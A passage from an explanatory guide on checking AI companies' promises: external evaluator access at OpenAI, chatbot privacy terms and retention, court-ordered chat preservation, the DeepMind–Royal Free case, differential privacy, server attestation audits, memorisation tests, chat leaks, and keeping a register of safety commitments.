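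Outsiders can't yet tell whose account is right. A company needs to protect confidential information even when it works with outsiders, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss former staff. But a company that wanted to hide retaliation could give the same reasons. Written policies, records of what each person shared and testimony under oath could settle the matter. Until some of that evidence is available, an assessor should record the reason for the dismissals as disputed.

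Whatever OpenAI's reasons for dismissing three people, the dismissals may also limit outside scrutiny. METR relied on OpenAI staff to explain the records, and employees who don't know what they may say to an evaluator will probably say less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes such rules much more easily than they can check the reasons for the dismissals.

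### The evaluators OpenAI invited next

OpenAI continued to work with METR, and on 16 November it signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argued that the agreements fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI instead offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed.

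OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled a different set of commitments, the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz found this plausible. He hoped this first phase would lead to the fuller access Altman had promised. An assessor should therefore record Altman's pledge as partly met so far and check whether later phases widen access.

The terms also differ between evaluators. METR can set its own priorities, but its first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to date. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it plans to publish findings too. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

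Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers of its reports should look for those refusals.

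## Checking privacy promises against terms, defaults and later changes

A company usually states a privacy promise briefly on its product pages and at much greater length in its terms, privacy policy and help pages. The longer version contains the exceptions, so an assessor should start there. Regulators can punish false privacy claims, but someone first has to establish what the company claimed.

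### How to read the terms

1. Which products and account types does the promise cover? The same model may come with different terms in a free app, a business account and another company's software.
2. What does the company collect? Besides typed text, this can include uploaded files, voice recordings, location and users' ratings of answers.
3. Does the company train models on this data unless users object? If the wording is only that it "may", record that it has permission, not that it does so.
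4. How can users refuse? Open a new account, find the setting and note what it leaves out, such as feedback.
5. How long does the company keep the data, and when does the period start? Deleting every chat after 30 days is much stricter than deleting a chat within 30 days of the user asking.
6. What are the exceptions? A company may keep chats longer for safety reviews or legal demands, or keep copies with the names removed.
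7. Can staff or contractors read the chats?
8. How young can users be, does the company check their age, and does it train on children's chats?
9. How can the terms change? Find out whether the company must warn users and whether new terms apply to data it already holds.

Besides keeping dated copies, the assessor should note the account type and country for each answer, and write "not specified" where the documents give none.

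### What six companies allowed themselves in 2025

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University asked similar questions about Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. They began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened new accounts and collected the policies that users see when they sign up, chat or change their settings.

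This produced 28 documents. The team sorted the relevant passages by hand, using categories based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, and a second member checked each person's work. They did not use language models for this because the models might have made things up.

King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. They included Anthropic in that count because it had announced a change shortly before they published. Business customers' data was usually exempt unless the customer chose to share it.

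Several companies also allowed themselves to use data from outside their chatbots. Microsoft listed Bing, MSN and interactions with advertisements among its sources of training data. Meta listed posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. Google and OpenAI disclosed that people may review chats, and Google warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

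Some of these findings are better supported than others. Amazon's written policies didn't mention training on chats, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in Nova that Amazon might keep interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table lists Amazon's default as "not specified". The table also lists Google as offering a clear way to refuse training, but the paper's text does not.

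King and colleagues reported that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google did so only if teenagers aged 13 to 18 agreed. The researchers inferred it for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because those companies accepted users from the age of 13 and had no separate rule for teenagers. But the paper's summary table lists Amazon as not allowing teenagers to have accounts. Microsoft said it did not train on the chats of logged-in users under 18, and Anthropic barred under-18s but did not require proof of age.

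Some of this confusion comes from the policies. OpenAI alone described its practices across six documents, and the researchers found it hard to check their answers against them all. An ordinary user is much less likely to find those answers. Companies usually email customers about major changes to the main policy but, according to King and colleagues, not about changes to supplementary policies.

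The study covers what the companies allowed themselves to do. King and colleagues took "may" to mean that a company does train on the data unless it explicitly says otherwise. That is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it is not enough to accuse a company of using data in a particular way. Technical tests can sometimes provide more direct evidence.

#### Why the default matters so much

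Most people never change a default setting, so a company that trains on chats unless users object will get far more data than one that asks first. Microsoft argued that more varied real conversations help Copilot serve different languages and regions. OpenAI labelled its training setting "Improve the model for everyone".

King and colleagues thought OpenAI's label was designed to make users feel guilty about refusing. They wanted lawmakers to require companies to ask permission first. Microsoft's argument is plausible, since volunteers might not be typical users, but it only shows that the data is useful, not that people who left the setting alone knew they had agreed.

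The table below gives the terms for individual users' accounts.

| Chatbot | Date of terms | Trains on chats by default? | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | May and June 2025 | Yes, but users can refuse | Indefinitely, or up to 30 days after the user deletes them, with legal and security exceptions |
| Claude (Anthropic) | August 2025 | Yes, but users can refuse | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
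| Copilot (Microsoft) | May 2025 | Yes, but users can refuse | Not indefinitely; the study gives no period |
| Gemini (Google) | May 2025 | Yes; the study is inconsistent on how clearly users can refuse | 18 months unless the user chooses 3 or 36; three years for chats that people have reviewed |
| Meta AI | May 2025 | Yes, with no clear way to refuse | No fixed limit |
| Nova (Amazon) | May 2025 | Apparently, judging by the notice in the product | Indefinitely |

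King and colleagues added that all six companies appeared to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly to investigate safety problems or check quality. OpenAI and Google also offered temporary chats, which they didn't use for training. OpenAI kept these for 30 days and Google kept them for three.

Several companies changed their policies during the study. These entries describe the policies in 2025, so anyone choosing a chatbot now should check them against the latest terms.

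### Anthropic reverses its default

To find out how a company has changed its privacy terms, an assessor needs copies from before and after. The Internet Archive keeps old copies of many web pages, and Open Terms Archive tracks changes to companies' terms.

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had "explicitly opted in". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, Open Terms Archive, 2025) compared the old privacy policy with its replacement and found that Anthropic could now train on chats unless users opted out, and that it had added device location to the data it collects automatically.

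Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced the change on 28 August. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions, but not business, government or education accounts, or access through the API. Anthropic would keep new and resumed chats for five years if people allowed training, and would keep the existing 30-day period for everyone else. It had set that 30-day default in an earlier change, described in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*.

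Anthropic said it wanted the chat data mainly to help its systems detect harmful content while flagging fewer harmless conversations, and to make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. The longer retention period would support both kinds of work.

These reasons are believable, because real attempts at fraud are useful for training a system to detect fraud. But they would also have applied when Anthropic was asking permission first, and Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement why it needed five years rather than one or two. King and colleagues describe developers as racing to find more training data, which may be part of the explanation.

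Anthropic changed what happened if users left the data-sharing setting alone. The announcement presented this as "giving users the choice" to share their data, but they already had that choice. According to ICAI's *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, already turned on. Someone who clicked the button without noticing the switch would have agreed to both the new terms and the training.

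Anthropic did more to inform people than companies that change a supplementary page without telling anyone. It notified existing users, and after the deadline, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. The new terms did not apply to old chats unless the user resumed them, and Anthropic promised not to use deleted chats for future training. But users can't withdraw data Anthropic has already used. Wheeler also found that Anthropic may process some content even after a user refuses, and that it now keeps feedback on Claude's answers for five years too.

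An assessor should therefore record that Anthropic ended, with notice, its practice of asking first, not that it broke a promise about existing chats. People who had chosen Claude for the old default still lost something they valued, unless they noticed the switch and turned it off.

Anthropic's announcement shows why dated copies are necessary. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note dated 17 September, gave 28 September as the deadline for users to choose. Anthropic's page is still dated 28 August but now gives the deadline as 8 October. The extra time was good for users, but anyone relying on today's page would misreport the original deadline.

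### A court overrides OpenAI's promise

OpenAI promised ChatGPT users that it would permanently remove chats from its systems within 30 days of their deleting them, but in 2025 a court ordered it to keep deleted chats.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted records of ChatGPT conversations to find out how often it reproduced their work. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to keep all the chat records it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or privacy law might require it.

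OpenAI's terms allowed for something like this. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) includes an exception to the promise to delete chats for those the company must keep "for legal or security reasons". That page dates from June, so an assessor should also check that the terms from before the order already included the exception.

The order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most customers using the API. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu accounts, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. OpenAI never stored those API customers' prompts or answers, so it had nothing to preserve.

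OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to lift it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he reasoned that some users might want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The two sides later agreed to end the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to almost 90 web domains that the publishers listed.

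For about four and a half months, OpenAI could not lawfully keep its promise to most users. An assessor should record the promise as overridden, because the company had disclosed the exception and fought the order. The effect on users could last much longer, since OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would continue to store a limited set of data dating from April to September, including chats that people had deleted. Only a small legal and security team could see it.

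#### The chats that publishers received

A separate dispute concerned 20 million chats that OpenAI had to hand over as evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that they were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, and that business accounts were exempt. The sample was not drawn from the deleted chats that OpenAI had saved under Wang's order.

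OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy and proposed searching for relevant conversations instead. Stein rejected both the objection and the proposal in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI complied after running the chats through a process meant to remove personal details. In March, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million records, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

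OpenAI is not the only company whose users' chats may be handed over in a lawsuit. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI complained that the court and the Times had relied on Anthropic's willingness to hand over five million chats in another case. A user who reads only the rules on training might not realise that strangers could also read their chats as part of a lawsuit.

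#### Did OpenAI stop deleting?

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They alleged that it had kept deleting chats after the order and, as a result, had to replace more than a million of the 20 million chats in the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also quoted Wang as referring in February to an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied.

OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). In August, the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). The motion's claims remain allegations unless the court accepts them. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported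 on 2 November that the publishers were also still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question.

Part of the publishers' complaint supports OpenAI's promise to its users. The publishers accused OpenAI of destroying billions of chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save. If they are right, OpenAI was doing what it had told users it would do, at least until the court ordered otherwise. This is better evidence than OpenAI's own assurances because the publishers had no reason to make the company look good.

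In the motion, the publishers also say that OpenAI had a collection of 78 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to use such data for research and to improve its services. A user who deletes a chat might expect every copy to disappear, but the 30-day promise leaves open whether it covers copies with identifying details removed, so an assessor should ask.

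### DeepMind and the Royal Free hospitals

An older case lasted long enough to test several privacy promises. In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, agreed to share patient records with DeepMind, a company Google had bought the previous year. The trust and DeepMind were developing Streams, an app to alert doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function.

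The trust supplied identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, most of whom did not have this condition. The agreement covered five years of patient history and could include information about HIV, abortions and drug overdoses. New Scientist revealed the extent of the agreement in April 2016.

DeepMind and the trust gave the public several assurances:

- They said that the trust could share the records without asking each patient because Streams was for patients' direct care.
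- DeepMind said that it operated independently of Google and would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services.
- In July 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers to examine its health work and publish annual reports. The panel could commission its own outside experts.

#### What the regulator found

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. DeepMind had used the records to test Streams before it was in use on the wards. The trust had not told patients enough about this use, which they would not have expected. The regulator was also not satisfied that the tests needed 1.6 million records.

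The regulator found against the trust because, under the law at the time, the trust was responsible for deciding how to use the records, while DeepMind processed them on its behalf. The regulator did not fine the trust but required it to correct the problems and commission an independent audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams at that time was lawful.

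DeepMind admitted in 2017 that it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its rules on patient data. It said it had concentrated on what clinicians wanted and should have done more to involve patients and the public.

#### The move to Google

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google Health. Critics said this broke DeepMind's promise to keep patient data separate from Google. DeepMind replied that the hospitals would still control the records and decide how anyone could use them. Google completed the transfer in September 2019, and the trust signed a new contract with Google. The independent review panel, which had published reports in 2017 and 2018, ended. Google announced in 2021 that it would retire Streams.

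Andrew Prismall, a former patient, then sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. To represent everyone at once, Prismall had to rely only on what all the patients had in common. Some records contained little sensitive information, so the judges held that a claim on that basis could not succeed for every patient. They did not find that the trust had been right to share the records.

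#### Which promises survived

The assurance about direct care didn't justify using the records to test the app, and the regulator held the trust responsible. DeepMind had relied on the same justification, but the regulator did not find that DeepMind broke the law.

DeepMind's health team also lost its independence from Google, and the reviewers meant to oversee it lost their role. Nothing that happened later could restore those two promises, though DeepMind could say that it had kept them while the arrangement lasted.

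Until the transfer, as far as the public record shows, DeepMind kept its promise not to link patient data with Google. Neither the regulator nor the reviewers reported that it had connected the records to people's Google accounts.

Whether Google kept the promise after the transfer depends on what "linked to Google products" meant. Streams had itself become a Google product, so on a literal reading Google broke the promise by taking it over. If the promise meant only that nobody would combine hospital records with data from services such as Gmail or advertising, Google may have kept it. The hospitals could still check this through their contracts, but the public no longer had an independent review panel reporting on it.

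## Testing data protection by technical means

A company describes in its privacy policy what it has decided to do with people's data, but it could still break that policy, by accident or on purpose. A technical safeguard limits what the company, or anyone who obtains its model, can do. Some safeguards come with a mathematical proof, and others produce evidence that outsiders can inspect.

But each of these techniques protects data at only one stage. A company could train a model that reveals almost nothing about any single chat while its staff read the training chats. It could also secure its servers well but run an app that copies each message before encrypting it.

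### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way of training a model, or publishing statistics, so that no single record has much influence on the result. Suppose D is a set of training data and D′ is the same set without one record. M is the training procedure, which involves some randomness. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would recite a particular phone number. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

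P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. In words, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ (delta). A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection.

For example, a model that never saw your phone number might still produce it by chance, with a probability of, say, one in a million. The table shows how high that probability could rise if the developer trains the model on a chat containing the number, when δ is negligible. It also shows how well a test could detect whether a record was in the training data if it wrongly flags 1% of the records that were not.

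| ε | e^ε | A one-in-a-million result becomes at most | Members the test can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million | 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.3% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 99.996% |

If a test wrongly flags 1% of non-members, differential privacy at ε = 1 limits it to catching about 2.7% of members. At ε = 8, the same calculation gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. Swapping the datasets with and without one person's record in the definition gives a limit of about 99.97%, which rules out almost nothing. Real attacks may catch far fewer members than these limits allow, but at ε = 8 the proof gives little reassurance.

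Protection also weakens with each release. Under the basic rule for combining results, ten releases from the same data, each at ε = 1, add up to ε = 10, and their δs add up too. More detailed accounting can often show a smaller total. A company that reports ε for one model should also report the total for all the models it trained on that data.

### Google's VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025, with differential privacy from the start. It capped each training example's effect on the model and added random noise. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion.

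Those figures describe the protection for a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for a person. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a short document that appeared seven times, the basic rule gives ε = 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million. Someone who wrote many documents would have even less protection.

This would matter more for a model trained on chats, because a user might mention the same illness in 50 conversations. To protect that user, a company should compare the data with and without everything the user wrote. *Differential privacy* researchers call this user-level protection. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses it for a collection of emails, but protects only single examples in a collection of mathematical web pages. User-level protection doesn't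 cover what other people write about the user.

Sinha and colleagues also tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training data and detected no memorisation, but they detected some in every earlier and later Gemma model they compared. The protection made VaultGemma less useful, however. They found that it performed similarly to ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size.

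VaultGemma also gets more facts wrong. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims on science topics were accurate on average, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Differential privacy may not explain the whole difference, because Google trained VaultGemma with an older recipe.

No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared by late 2026. Some researchers apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, does this with a model that completes programmers' code. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power, but Sinha and colleagues warn that applying differential privacy only at this stage does not protect data the model memorised earlier. If a company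 calls a model "private", an assessor should ask what ε and δ are, what counts as one record, and which stages of training the guarantee covers.

### Keeping data on the device

A company can't misuse data it never receives. In federated learning, the company sends a copy of a model to many phones. Each phone trains its copy on the user's data and returns only the changes to the model. The company averages the changes and sends out an improved version.

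The user's messages stay on the phone, but the changes can still reveal something about them. Developers can reduce this risk by adding noise to the changes or encrypting them so that the server learns only their total. An assessor should therefore check what data leaves the phone, in addition to confirming that the messages stay there.

### Sealed servers and remote attestation

The largest models don't fit on a phone, so the phone has to send its request to a server, which must decrypt the request to answer it. Some companies process these requests in a sealed part of a server that is meant to keep out even their own administrators. Remote attestation lets a phone check what software is running in that sealed part before it sends the request.

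Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company does this for AI requests from its devices:

1. Apple records a fingerprint of each version of the server software in a public log. Anyone can detect an attempt to remove or alter an entry.
2. When a server starts, its security chip allows only software that Apple has signed. The chip also holds a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to copy.
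3. The server sends the phone a signed statement containing its software's fingerprint and a public key.
4. The phone checks that the server has a valid certificate and that the fingerprint appears in the log.
5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it.
6. The server answers and deletes the request.

Apple also sends requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address. This makes it harder for an attacker who controls one server to target a particular person.

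Outsiders can inspect much of this system. Apple promises to publish the software behind every log entry, and its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers tools for running the software on a Mac, source code for some important parts, and rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. But Apple can take up to 90 days to publish software after logging it, so phones may send data to a version that no outsider has yet examined. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that a log stops an operator from secretly installing a malicious version, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected the software.

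Users also have to trust whoever makes the chips and certifies the keys. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argued that attestation gives Apple's users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. An outside observer monitors Apple's hardware checks, but a user can't repeat them.

Apple has since started running some requests on Google servers with Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the most sensitive components there rely on security hardware from at least two independent suppliers, which should make it harder for any one supplier to fake an attestation. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so an assessor should check whether they are all now in place.

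### What audits of Google and Meta found

Google runs a similar service, Private AI Compute, and hired the security firm NCC Group to review it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 person-days of work by ten consultants. It concludes that the system gave users strong protection against a rogue employee, but not against Google "as a whole organization".

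Part of the reason is that an Apple phone checks the server's fingerprint itself, while in the system that NCC Group reviewed, the phone trusted a key built into its software and Google's own central system checked the servers. If Google approved a modified server that copied users' data, the phone would not detect it. Google publishes fingerprints of its server software and said it would later let experts inspect the attestation evidence.

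Anderson and colleagues thought some trust in Google was unavoidable, because Google designs the chips that process the unencrypted data. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are far too slow for modern AI models.

One of the most notable flaws the auditors found might let an attacker identify users from the timing of their requests, though it would be hard to exploit. The auditors did not examine the phone apps or the underlying technology that seals Google's general-purpose servers. In a brief about the service, Google wrote that an external auditor had "validated" that its design met strict privacy and security guidelines. That is fair but incomplete, because the brief leaves out the auditors' warning about Google itself.

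Meta's Private Processing is a sealed system for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues that its auditors found before launch, eight of them serious. Two show how a sealed server can fail even when its attestation looks valid:

- The server loaded some settings after taking its software's fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to load code that copied messages, and the fingerprint would not have changed.
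- The server's signed statement did not include anything specific to the current connection. An attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its statement indefinitely to impersonate it.

Meta fixed both. Before launch, it had fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four, and it explained why it left the other eight, which were minor. NCC Group audited the system separately and listed 21 issues, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

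The number of issues doesn't show that Meta's system is less safe than Google's, since the auditors examined different things. The audits show that Meta's description of its design would not have been enough to judge the system's safety, because people following a sound design had still made serious mistakes. Trail of Bits thinks other companies are likely to make the same mistakes.

The protection also covers only the features that use Private Processing. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised to make these features optional and to be open about which ones use it. An assessor can check both promises in the app, but should not assume that the results apply to Meta's other chatbots.

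### Testing what a model remembers

Researchers can also test a finished model for traces of its training data. A model has memorised a passage if it is much more likely to produce that passage than similar text it was not trained on. In membership inference, the tester already has a passage and tries to work out whether the developer trained the model on it.

A fair test of memorisation must compare training text with unseen text, because a good model can complete many sentences by guessing. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* using OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage word for word.

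| Length of continuation | Exact matches, training text | False-positive rate, from newer text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at 10 tokens could therefore have been ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens, ordinary prediction explains almost none of it. Even the 0.04% is too high, because it came from a single passage that was not new to the model.

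These are averages for Wikipedia, and a model may have memorised particular documents much better. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a newer book by the same author for comparison, and found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. But they calculated that only 12.3% would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage. A tester who stopped there would have missed about four-fifths of what the model had memorised.

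#### Membership inference

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 small language models to find out how well membership inference can work. They trained each model on a random half of a large pool of web text. By comparing models trained with and without a passage, they learned how training on it changed a model's behaviour, then used this to judge whether another model had been trained on it.

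They measured success by how often the test ranked a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. Under typical training conditions, the test always scored below 0.7. It did better when a model was trained on the same data repeatedly, reaching 0.797 after ten passes.

Of the 1,000 passages that the test rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. None of the 713 was easy to extract, as even the most exposed would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A test can therefore find some evidence that a person's data was in a model's training set even when the model is unlikely to repeat that data. This evidence could be harmful by itself if, for instance, the training set contained only data from patients with a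 particular disease.

Outsiders usually can't repeat this experiment on a commercial model, because they would need similar training data and enough computing power to train many similar models. Hayes and colleagues' largest models had about 1 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for much larger ones.

#### Planting test records

A developer can test its own model more directly by planting invented records, known as canaries, in the training data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind at Google, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They planted 3,000 canaries, kept another 3,000 out for comparison, and tested whether they could tell the two groups apart.

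Detection depended heavily on the type of text. Unusual but roughly email-like passages were the easiest to detect, ahead of random words and made-up personal details. In some tests with differential privacy, these passages leaked when every other type gave only a weak signal. An auditor who had used one of the other types might have passed the model. Mitchell and colleagues also detected canaries using only new emails that the model had written, so such "synthetic" data isn't necessarily safe to publish.

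Canary tests can also overstate how easily real records would leak. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that the words around a planted secret greatly affect whether a model memorises it, and that planting more canaries can dramatically increase memorisation.

A test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because a different prompt, a longer search or a better method might find a leak. Cooper and colleagues make no claim either way about a passage that fails their test. Mitchell and colleagues call low measured leakage "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private, and recommend using differential privacy as well.

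### How chats have leaked

A chat can also leak without becoming training data. In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a service that offers access to many AI models, had left 17.6 million files exposed in online storage. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) says the files included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) says they also included business documents.

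Nobody confirmed that a criminal had copied the files, but the exposure disproves any assurance that only the service and its customers could read them. It doesn't show that the model developers leaked anything. Someone who uses a model through another company needs to check that company's data protection as well as the developer's.

Chatbot websites may also pass on conversations as part of their normal operation. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined 42 of these sites, including specialised services for health, law and education. They recorded what a browser sent after each action and found that 21 sites sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' exact prompts. Many also sent users' email addresses, which could link a conversation to a person. For those nine sites, this refutes any claim that only the chatbot company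 receives what people type. Visitors might not suspect this, because the page looks the same whether or not it shares their prompts.

The security firm Dragos looked for leaks that a browser can't reveal. From July to November 2026, HD Moore and his team sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a different invented secret, such as a password or a web address. They sent each secret only once and could see any attempt to use it, so they could trace the attempt to the service that had received the secret. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, reports that three providers had suffered breaches without knowing, and that some resellers had recorded prompts and ignored privacy settings. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, reports that outsiders had opened the addresses and tried the login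 details.

This refutes the affected providers' claims that they kept prompts confidential, even if the providers believed those claims. The method can't show that the other providers did so, because someone who steals a secret but never uses it leaves no trace. Both reports are also second-hand, so Dragos's own account is a better starting point for accusing a particular provider.

### Matching promises to tests

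"We cannot read your data" is a much stronger promise than "we do not read your data", which depends on how staff behave. The table lists the evidence that would test some common promises.

| Promise | Evidence that would test it | What could still be wrong after a good result |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not train on your data" | An audit of the training data and where it came from; invented phrases planted in chats after opting out, with memorisation tests on later models | A model may have trained on a phrase without memorising it |
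| "We delete it" | An audit of storage, backups and logs after the deadline; sworn testimony; for sealed servers, inspection of the published software | The company may keep copies with names removed, or a model it trained on the data before deleting it |
| "We cannot read it" | Attestation that the user's device checks; published server software; an outside audit that includes the app | The chip maker may have built in a way to copy data |
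| "We do not share it" | A record of what the website or app sends; planted secrets that reveal when someone uses them | The company's servers may pass on data that nobody visibly uses |
| "It never leaves your device" | Inspection of the app and everything it sends | A later update may change what the app sends |
| "Our model will not reveal it" | A differential privacy guarantee with ε, δ and the unit it protects; memorisation tests that include unseen text for comparison | Someone with many records may have little protection, and the company still holds the originals |

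## Following safety and disclosure promises over time

A company can keep a promise for years and then change it, so a single check is not enough. Safety promises are especially easy to lose track of because many apply only if something happens, such as a model becoming able to carry out cyberattacks. An assessor can keep a register of these promises and update it whenever a deadline passes or a company changes the wording of one.

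### How to keep a register

Each entry should record:

- the exact words, with a saved copy of the page;
- the date the company made the promise;
- the date it is due, or the event that would oblige the company to act;
- the evidence, including the company's own explanation;
- the status, and when the assessor last checked it.

Five statuses cover most cases:

- **Kept:** the company did what it promised by the due date.
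- **Late:** it did so after the due date.
- **Weakened before it was tested:** it loosened or withdrew the promise before the due date or event arrived.
- **Broken:** the due date or event arrived and the company did not do what it had promised.
- **Cannot be determined:** the evidence is not public, or the wording allows more than one answer.

An overdue promise counts as broken until the company fulfills it, after which it counts as late. When a company rewrites a promise, the assessor should give the old entry a final status and open a new one for the new wording, because overwriting the old entry would leave a list of only the promises that companies still find convenient.

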